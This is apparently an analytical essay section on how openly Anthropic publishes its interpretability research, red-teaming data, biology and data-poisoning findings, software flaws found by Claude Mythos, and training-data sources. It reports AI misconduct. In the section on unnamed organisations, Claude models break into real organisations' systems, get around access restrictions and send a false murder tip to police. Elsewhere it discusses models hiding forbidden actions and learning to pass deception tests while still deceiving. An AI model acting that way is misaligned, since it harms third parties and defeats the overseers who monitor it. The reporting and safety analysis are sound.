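Anthropic's interpretability team has published on its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, since December 2021. The first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed toy transformers with at most two layers. The induction heads paper covered 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) went back to a one-layer model to test the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into "features", many of which match a recognisable concept. In 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied that tool to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In March 2025 the team published two papers on circuit tracing, which follows the steps a model takes to answer a single prompt, and applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the main papers of 2026 is Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and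 colleagues' *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

| Work | Model studied | Size and architecture | Code and weights | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework*, 2021 | Toy transformers | Given | Some visualisation code, no weights | Yes, by training similar models |
| Induction heads, 2022 | 34 models | Given | No weights | Yes for the small models, at great cost for the largest |
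| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | One-layer transformer | Given | No weights, but a detailed recipe | Yes |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Withheld | Neither | Only on other models |
| Circuit tracing, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Withheld | Code for open models two months later | Only on other models |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Withheld; layer described as "middle-to-late" | Training code, and trained tools for open models | Only on other models |

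This changed in 2024, when the team moved from research models to models that Anthropic sells. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the largest autoencoder had about 34 million features and read from the middle of the network, but it doesn't say how many layers or parameters the network had. Anthropic generally keeps the size of its commercial models secret. A layer count alone would do little to help a rival build a stronger model, but it would help them estimate what Claude costs to run, so commercial interest explains the omission at least as well as concern about accelerating AI progress.

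Knowing the size wouldn't let anyone repeat the experiments either. Researchers would need the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and to get those they would need the weights. Customers who use Claude over the internet receive only text. Releasing the weights would give away the product and let anyone remove its safeguards, so the commercial and misuse reasons for withholding them are both strong. Anthropic did let the public check one result in a limited way. For about a day in May 2024, it offered a version of Claude in which researchers had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and people could see that the model kept bringing up the bridge.

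Since 2025 Anthropic has partly made up for this by releasing tools that work on other developers' models. In May 2025 it open-sourced a circuit-tracing library that participants in its fellowship programme had built with the research group Decode Research. The library runs on small models with public weights, including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, and the website Neuronpedia lets people explore the results without writing code. Outsiders can therefore test whether the method works but not check the papers' findings about Claude.

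Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed the same pattern. Their method uses one language model to turn an activation into a written description and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, and by the end the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions can contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions, so the researchers corroborated their main case studies by other means.

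In one of those case studies, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. An outsider could perhaps have reproduced the behaviour by chance, but could not have diagnosed it without access to both Claude's activations and its training data.

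Withholding the method probably wouldn't have kept it from others for long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related approach at about the same time, which also gives outsiders some reason to trust the method.

Another 2026 paper shows how open tools can improve through use, as 1a3orn predicted. In July, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing. That paper introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had presented a better version in *Circuits Updates* that incorporated a fix from a separate forum post. They released the code and a demonstration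 on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Secrecy about architecture also makes it harder to tell whether other people's research applies to the large laboratories' models. In November 2026 the start-up Goodfire reported that individual neurons in language models are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) regretted that nobody outside those laboratories could tell whether techniques like Goodfire's work on their models, because the architectures aren't public. The user thought at least some of the work would probably carry over.

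### The priorities update of December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved away from its original goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. Over the previous year it had shifted its focus to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

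One reason for the shift is that developers may soon learn less from what their models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, including through cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

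On publication, Lindsey wrote that there is a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" and pointed to the team's published investigations of recent cybersecurity incidents. This is not a promise to publish every such investigation, and Anthropic can explain what went wrong without revealing a model's size or releasing its weights.

Hobbhahn and Chan considered detection methods less likely to speed up AI progress than foundational insights, so by their standards the new direction should make publishing easier. But they also warned that developers might train models against a published test for deception, and that the models could learn to pass it while still deceiving in ways it doesn't cover. The new direction makes that worry more pressing. Anthropic now runs monitors based partly on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though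 Lindsey cautions that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Knowing what these monitors look for could help someone misuse Claude, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold details about them. That reason hardly applied to a one-layer transformer in 2023.

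## Dangerous details: biology, attacks on models and software flaws

Safety research can produce dangerous material. Researchers who test whether a model will help someone build a weapon record its answers, and those who search software for flaws compile a list of ways to break in. Neither is of much use to competitors, so preventing misuse is the more likely reason for withholding them. Anthropic's decisions have varied considerably. In 2022 it published almost all of a large collection of attacks on its own models, but a year later it published only general conclusions from a study of biological weapons.

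### The red-teaming dataset of 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic released 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful output from models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. They had paid 324 American crowdworkers to make these attempts in conversation with the models. Each record contains the conversation, the size and type of the model, and the worker's rating of the attack's success. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks and some of them reused a template. The main finding was that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack successfully as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend.

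An appendix lists five arguments for releasing the data and five against. One argument for release is that researchers could use the data to study attacks, build filters for harmful text and automate some of the testing. Another is that few other groups could afford to collect it. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers alone at $60,000 or more, and the full cost at at least ten times that. A smaller public dataset of the same kind already seemed useful. Ganguli and colleagues also wanted to strengthen a norm of sharing, since most organisations that attack their own models have good reasons to keep quiet about what they find.

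There were also arguments against releasing the data. Someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model or to find weaknesses in chatbots already in use. It might upset readers, and the filter for personal information might have missed something. There was also a commercial argument, that people could pick out the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press.

The worry about harmful models was realistic. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that in June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a chatbot on hateful posts from a public forum. But this case also suggests that withholding the dataset would have prevented little, because anyone who wants to train a hateful chatbot can find material elsewhere.

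Before deciding whether to release the data, Ganguli and colleagues read a sample of it and consulted academics and three people from companies deploying language models. Most of these advisers favoured release. The researchers then removed every record that their filter flagged for possible personal information, even though the model had invented some of the addresses, and published the rest. They acknowledged deciding "in a vacuum" and said they would have preferred to discuss the decision in a neutral forum.

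Readers who disagree with this decision can still see how Anthropic made it. Anthropic later reported in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that one red-teaming dataset, probably this one, had been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. That is weak evidence that the release helped, because a download count doesn't show what people did with the data.

### Biology in 2023

The crowdworkers could tell when a reply was offensive, but they probably couldn't judge whether instructions for making a weapon would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialists for such topics. Anthropic did this for biology and described the project in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (26 July 2023).

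Over six months, Anthropic and biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing whether the company's model would produce harmful biological information, such as how to design or acquire weapons. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools applied to the public version. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities.

Anthropic published its conclusions in general terms. The best models at the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most but not all of the areas studied, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would. It judged the effect to be small at the time but growing fast, and worried that serious risks might arrive within two or three years. It also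 reported that output filters and changes in training reduced the danger, and that it had already deployed both.

Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive" and left out the questions, the answers, the test scores and the names of the areas where the model did well. Most of these omissions are easy to accept. Even a list of those areas would be an attention hazard, because it would show an attacker where to start. The case for withholding the scores is weaker, because Anthropic could have shown how they rose with model size without naming a topic.

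Anthropic briefed governments and other AI laboratories on the details and offered to share findings with other "appropriate audiences", a term it did not define. It also said it was trying out a procedure for developers and others to report such risks to one another.

Outside readers had to take on trust the main claim, that models gave attackers extra help. Anthropic listed a measured comparison between a model and a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run repeatedly, so the claim seems to have rested largely on expert judgement. Anthropic also warned that people might extract dangerous abilities from models whose weights are public. This warning suited its business, because it sells access to models whose weights are secret, although that doesn't make the warning wrong.

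### Attacks on models

Security researchers had an established way to report dangerous findings privately, and Anthropic wanted AI developers to have one too. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, it proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and remedies. In 2024, Anthropic shared a paper on a jailbreak with other developers before publishing it. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training.

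An October 2025 study of data poisoning was harder to handle this way, because anyone who trains a model needed to know about it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the text a model will learn from, so that the model later misbehaves. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is an enormous amount of text, so the attack looked impractical.

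In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the absolute number of documents matters instead. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tried to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Anthropic reported that as few as 250 documents were enough, and that the number stayed nearly the same however large the model and its training data were.

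The result could encourage attackers, since it shows that poisoning a model takes much less work than everyone thought. Anthropic acknowledged this risk but argued that publishing would help the field overall, according to The Decoder. It said defenders have the advantage against poisoning because they can go back and inspect both the data and the finished model. It said they most need to know that the attack is possible, so that they don't rely on defences that detect only large amounts of bad data.

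This argument is fairly convincing for this experiment, because the backdoor only made a model produce nonsense and so gave attackers no harmful behaviour to copy. The study also didn't help them get documents into a developer's training data, which is the hard part. The argument would be weaker for a more damaging backdoor. The Decoder noted that nobody yet knew whether similar methods could make a model write insecure code or drop its safeguards, and that earlier studies suggested this was much harder.

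### Software flaws and Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike dangerous biology, software flaws can usually be fixed, which makes their details much less dangerous. Coordinated disclosure relies on this. At first, the person who finds a flaw tells only the maintainer, the company or volunteers responsible for the software. The maintainer writes a patch to fix it, and users get some time to install the patch before the finder publishes the details. If the maintainer misses a deadline, the finder normally publishes anyway. This puts pressure on slow maintainers and lets users protect themselves, but it can also expose people who have no patch to install.

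Anthropic's policy in spring 2026 gave maintainers 90 days. Once a patch was out, the company would generally wait another 45 days before publishing full technical details.

The policy came under strain on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use them. Anthropic (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use the model to repair important software before others had anything similar.

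When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they left out the technical details of these and often the name of the software. They gave no details of the browser exploits. They described a few patched flaws at length, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

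Carlini and colleagues also published two complete exploits that the model had written for older Linux flaws. This choice was more debatable, since the same post warns that known flaws can be more dangerous than new ones because many people are slow to install patches. They thought these two added no risk because the patches were more than a year old and both exploits needed a setting that well-secured machines usually turn off. They wanted to show the model's skill on flaws they were free to discuss, and admitted that their silence about the others made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

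To make up for this, Anthropic published 15 cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file that gives the same string. A company can therefore publish the string now and the file later, and anyone can check that the two match. The 15 hashes were of reports and exploits involving browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen, cryptography software and other targets. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

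Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a hash shows only that a file exists, and that the file could even be empty. The hash becomes useful later, because it keeps Anthropic from replacing a disappointing finding with a better one. Fifteen documents are also too few to confirm a claim about thousands of flaws.

By July 2026 Anthropic had not replaced any of the 15 hashes. It had probably not broken its promise yet, since the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August. A limited search found no record of what happened to the hashes afterwards.

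### What Anthropic disclosed later

In May 2026 Anthropic extended the idea to far more findings. It launched a public dashboard with a ledger that lists a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, an entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic contacts the maintainer. It then also shows how severe the flaw is, and the name of the software appears once the deadline for secrecy has passed. Readers can then download the document and check it against the hash.

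The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. A sceptic can therefore rely only on the day a hash first appeared in public. The ledger also uses a longer type of hash than the April post, so readers can't find the original 15 hashes in it just by comparing strings.

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
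| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The last row shows progress, but Anthropic's April measure shows less. In April, more than 99% of all the possible flaws the model had found were unpatched. By the same measure, 98% still had no patch in November, although some of these will turn out not to be real flaws. Finding flaws has become much faster than checking and repairing them, and Anthropic says human review is the slowest step.

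It is harder to tell how many flaws Anthropic disclosed on time. The November dashboard has no headline figure for findings that the company has revealed in full. It lists about 95 public entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, out of 230 assigned to the project's findings. For the others, either the secrecy period had not ended or the body that assigned the number had not yet published the entry. Anthropic can also reveal a flaw that has no CVE entry, so the number of public entries doesn't measure how many flaws it disclosed on time.

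In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to deal with high-severity and critical flaws that were past the 90-day limit but still secret, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026). From 1 January 2027 it will publish any that remain unfixed. The policy always allowed exceptions, and publishing an unpatched flaw just to meet a deadline could have hurt the software's users. But Anthropic's headline figures did not include the number of overdue flaws, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it used those exceptions.

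At the same time, Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the limit from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027. The usual wait after a patch falls from 45 days to 30. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic can still grant a two-week extension to a maintainer who is making progress.

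Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic made the change because other people with AI tools are now more likely to find the same flaws. A 90-day limit makes sense if a flaw is likely to stay secret that long, but if an attacker may find it next week, waiting mostly keeps users from protecting themselves. The risk of misuse, which had justified secrecy in April, therefore became a reason to publish faster within the same year.

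Anthropic also relaxed a rule that required its Glasswing partners to keep their findings within the programme. In May 2026 it let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers and the public, provided that they followed normal disclosure practice, according to Quartz (2026). According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that the partners themselves had first asked for confidentiality. If so, some of the early secrecy served the partners' interests, which may have been commercial as well as protective.

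### Were the claims overstated?

Some security specialists doubted the April claims from the start. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the blog flyingpenguin complained that the system card, the 244-page document that accompanied the model, didn't count the new flaws, list them or break them down by severity. The blog also described Project Glasswing as "regulatory capture dressed up poorly as restraint". Its complaint about the system card was reasonable, although Carlini and colleagues had published some of the evidence in their separate post. They reported that hired experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

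The dashboard now includes most of the information the blog found missing. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them as real. These firms work with Anthropic on the project, so they aren't fully independent, but the maintainers who issued patches had no obvious reason to favor the company.

Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings, almost the same share as in April. But most of those findings were in the "high" category, where the two nearly always agreed. Claude rated 302 flaws as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56%. They usually lowered the others to "high". Anthropic says the ratings differ because the firms know the rules of each software project and Claude doesn't.

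The firms rated 1,411 of the 1,868 findings as high or critical. This makes the April claim of "thousands" of high-severity flaws believable, especially since the dashboard leaves out closed-source software. The figures don't quite confirm the claim, because they also include flaws that other Claude models found.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity called it a meaningful first step but found several problems:

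- Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories, but the ledger revealed only 27 findings. It did not include the one numbered flaw from the April announcement.
- Ten findings were already past the 90-day limit and still secret, and another 168 would reach it within a month.
- The ledger gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them, so readers could not see why Claude rated some flaws too highly.
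- One part of the policy promised details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner. Another part said that Anthropic would wait 45 days after a patch.

Anthropic has dealt with some of this. The flaw missing from the ledger was on the dashboard by November, along with many more findings. The two parts of the policy are still hard to reconcile, although the 45-day period is now 30 days. Anthropic may mean to release an outline first and the full technical details later, but the policy doesn't say so clearly.

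Garrity also noticed that some patches were older than Anthropic's reports of the flaws. In one case, the company AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. This makes the model's findings look a little less exclusive and supports the reason Anthropic later gave for shorter deadlines. Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at the early pace. The backlog has since grown, as the models added about 15,000 possible flaws between late May and November while Anthropic reported about 3,500 to maintainers.

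Similar doubts apply to later models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest test results, partly because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools. Outsiders can check a claim about a software flaw once the flaw is patched and published, but no comparable event makes an internal test public.

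### Organisations that Anthropic did not name

A victim's identity can be a dangerous detail. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It did not name the organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Anthropic made the same choice for a set of milder cases on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes times Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around a restriction on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that one model sent a false murder tip to the police.

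Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some other details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because the organisations had asked not to be named. The first reason is about preventing misuse and is sound for as long as the weaknesses remain. The second is closer to ordinary confidentiality and could apply indefinitely, because an organisation may prefer to stay anonymous long after it has repaired its website. Anthropic didn't say whether it would publish the names later, as it does with details of software flaws. It notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, so the government could check its account, but the public has to rely on the company's word that the real-world effects were minimal.

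Anthropic gave a similar assurance in the more serious July cases, saying that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the break-ins. The office of US Rep. Casar replied in a letter that no one outside the company could evaluate this claim "while you withhold the logs". The office also complained that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about their results.

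Anthropic has mainly responded by arranging to share transcripts with METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed the redactions in several of Anthropic's risk reports. This protects the organisations' identities, but the public cannot see the logs and has to rely on METR's access and judgement.

The arrangement led Anthropic to find a fourth break-in, from January 2026, before METR had published anything. While assembling the transcripts in August, Anthropic noticed a group that its first search had missed, which included the break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses the break-in and reports a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

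## Secrecy about training data

A language model learns from training data, which can include web pages, books, code, pictures and its users' conversations. Anthropic says little about the data it used to train Claude. Books are an important part of that data, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from a copyright lawsuit.

### What Anthropic discloses

A developer can be open about its training data without releasing it. It can name its sources, say how much came from each, list the rights holders it paid, explain what it filtered out, and say whether it trained on customers' chats. Anthropic covers these points in several places, including the system card it publishes with each new model, such as the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also covers them in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form required by European law, which it filled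 in for Claude Opus 5 in July.

| | System card, September 2026 | EU summary, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public internet, public and private datasets, AI-generated data | Also names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and mentions "acquired physical texts" |
| Amounts | Nothing | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images |
| Licences | Nothing | Anthropic has licences from rights holders but names none of them |
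| Filtering | Removal of duplicates, "classification" | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking of illegal content |
| Customers' chats | Nothing | Chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it |

The system card covers data in a single paragraph, most of it about ClaudeBot, the program that collects web pages for Anthropic. It says ClaudeBot follows standard practice when website owners ask that their pages not be copied, and that Anthropic does not access password-protected pages. By contrast, Anthropic's first paper on assistants, in 2021, gave the exact amount of training data, 400 billion tokens, and the share that was Python code.

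The card also gives less information about customer data than the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, which listed data from users who opt in, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Readers now have to look in the privacy documents, which don't quite match that wording. The privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, covers what users type and what Claude replies "unless users opt out". That includes people who never touch the setting, whom the Opus 4.5 card's wording leaves out.

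Anthropic was more candid about filtering in August 2025, when it wrote that it was still "in the process of adopting" measures to keep child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images out of its training data (Anthropic, 2025). The 2026 summary lists general methods for removing illegal content but omits when Anthropic introduced them and how well they work.

### What the book lawsuit revealed

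In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic in a federal court in San Francisco for copying their books. Judge William Alsup set out the main facts in a June 2025 ruling. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another site, the Pirate Library Mirror. It kept the files as a permanent library, even after deciding not to train on them any more.

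Anthropic then turned to printed books. In early 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". It spent tens of millions of dollars on the effort and bought millions of books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But he did not accept that defence for the pirated library, and that part of the case was heading for trial when Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 books at about $3,000 each. A judge gave it final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million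 for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

Readers could have guessed very little of this from Anthropic's public statements at the time. In a statement on copyright, Anthropic (2023) wrote that models learn facts, patterns and other "uncopyrightable information" from "myriad pieces of input data". An older version of *How do you use personal data in model training?*, an Anthropic help page from around April 2024, listed three sources, including public information on the internet and datasets licensed from other businesses. A pirate library is on the internet, so the first description may be literally true, but few readers would have understood it that way. Scanned paperbacks fit neither description. The page that replaced it adds a fourth source, users' chats and coding sessions, but does not mention books.

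In early 2026, the court unsealed over 4,000 pages of documents, which showed that the scanning was code-named Project Panama. Anthropic had wanted to keep it quiet, and an internal planning document included the line "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

The sentence doesn't explain why. Landymore, in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, took it to mean that the company knew destroying books would look bad. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post, offers some support for this, since some people inside Anthropic had worried about how the project would look. Competition and legal risk are other possible reasons, since a rival that heard of the plan might have started buying the same books, and in early 2024 nobody knew how a court would view it. Safety seems a much less likely reason, because scanning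 a used book doesn't make it more dangerous.

Oddly, the project Anthropic tried to hide turned out to be the lawful one. If it had announced in 2024 that it was buying and scanning books, it would have had bad press and perhaps another lawsuit, but on Alsup's reasoning it would probably have won.

### California's law

Two laws now require developers to say more. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to the public since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists 12 things the summary must cover, including:

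- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- when the developer collected the data and when it first used them.

California Civil Code section 3111 requires a developer to post a "high-level" summary of its training data before each new release or substantial change. The law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. It also sets no penalties, though according to the law firm Perkins Coie, a legislative analysis predicted enforcement under California's unfair competition law. A California Assembly committee wrote that the bill was meant to let Californians "make informed decisions" about the AI systems they use.

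Anthropic's filing names no dataset. Goodwin found that it gives more context than OpenAI's, such as explaining that a web crawler collects the public data, but that both companies describe their data only in broad categories. Anthropic wrote that its data "may include" copyrighted material that others own.

The most detailed criticism comes from Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*. An AI detector classified the whole filing as machine-written, and the title of the file still contained the word "DRAFT". How Anthropic wrote the document matters less than what is missing from it, and Johnston found several gaps:

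- Anthropic gave the amount of data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.
- For the dates of collection it referred readers to its system cards, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, didn't contain them.
- It gave no dates at all for the first use of any dataset.
- It mentioned neither the scanned books nor the pirated libraries.

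Johnston concluded that the filing does not meet even the law's minimum requirements. This conclusion is convincing for the dates, which the law clearly requires. It is less certain for the pirated libraries, because the law covers data used to train a system, and Alsup's objection was to how Anthropic had acquired and kept the files. If none of those books went into a model released since 2022, Anthropic had no duty to list them. Omitting the scanned books is harder to excuse, since Anthropic bought them for training.

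Johnston also thought Anthropic's filing might still be the best of its kind. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, posted a similarly vague filing and sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it forces the company to give up trade secrets without compensation.

### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content for each general-purpose model. The duty began in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) said that no meaningful summary had appeared for any of the big new models. Leading developers had still published nothing to assess by March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026).

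Anthropic's summary for Opus 5, dated ten days before enforcement began, gives more detail than the California filing. It gives the amount of data as more than 10 trillion tokens, while the filing gave it as "billions of tokens." It also includes the period in which ClaudeBot collected web pages, March 2024 to July 2026, and confirms that Anthropic pays some rights holders. Anthropic also discloses in the summary that it may train on data from its employees' use of unreleased models.

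It also settles one of Johnston's questions. Johnston suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude on audio because Claude has a voice mode. Anthropic answered "not applicable" for audio, but it also reported that some of the training data came from speech-to-text models. So Claude has probably learned from transcripts of recordings, though Anthropic doesn't say whose recordings they were.

Other answers give little information. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's form asks developers to list the websites that supplied the most data. Anthropic instead named types of site, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and said that its data included domains ending in .com, .org and .net. The figure of 10 trillion tokens is not very informative either, because it is the bottom of the highest band on the form. Maynard noticed that a small open model with 3 billion parameters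 falls in the same band as a frontier system. Anthropic mentions the scanned books in one sentence that hardly anyone would understand without having followed the lawsuit: "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts."

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries using a method introduced in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). *Claude Opus 5* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. The summary gets full marks for clarity about the company's crawler and none for clarity about private datasets and user data.

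### Comparison with other developers

The lab's wider list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, puts Anthropic slightly below its two main American rivals.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
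| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had said which websites it crawls or mentioned a data source involved in a current lawsuit. The lab credited Anthropic with publishing separate summaries for individual models, which makes it easier to tell which data went into which model. But it could find no summary for six Claude models that it thinks need one, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Google and OpenAI also have gaps, and the differences among the large companies are small.

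The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from data and labour to the effects of their products. In the first edition, in October 2023, Anthropic scored 36 overall and got none of the 10 points for data. Its overall score rose to 51 in May 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to report on themselves. The December 2025 edition used revised questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Anthropic scored 46, ahead of Google (41), OpenAI (35), Meta (31) and xAI (14), but far behind IBM (95). Data was among the subjects the industry as a whole disclosed least about. Anthropic therefore does fairly well on overall transparency, but the European grades for data alone put it in the middle of a secretive group.

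Better disclosure forms might not change this much. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare data transparency rules to nutrition labels in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They argue that the rules often fall short of their aims because lawmakers have given too little attention to research on what makes disclosure work.

### Why keep data secret?

The commercial reason for secrecy clearly applies to training data. Choosing, cleaning and mixing data takes a lot of money and experimentation, and Goodwin calls the result the "secret recipe" of a model. Competitors would also like to know which publishers Anthropic pays, and how much. Competition seems to have made the whole industry disclose less. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing comparable for GPT-4, as Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) points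 out.

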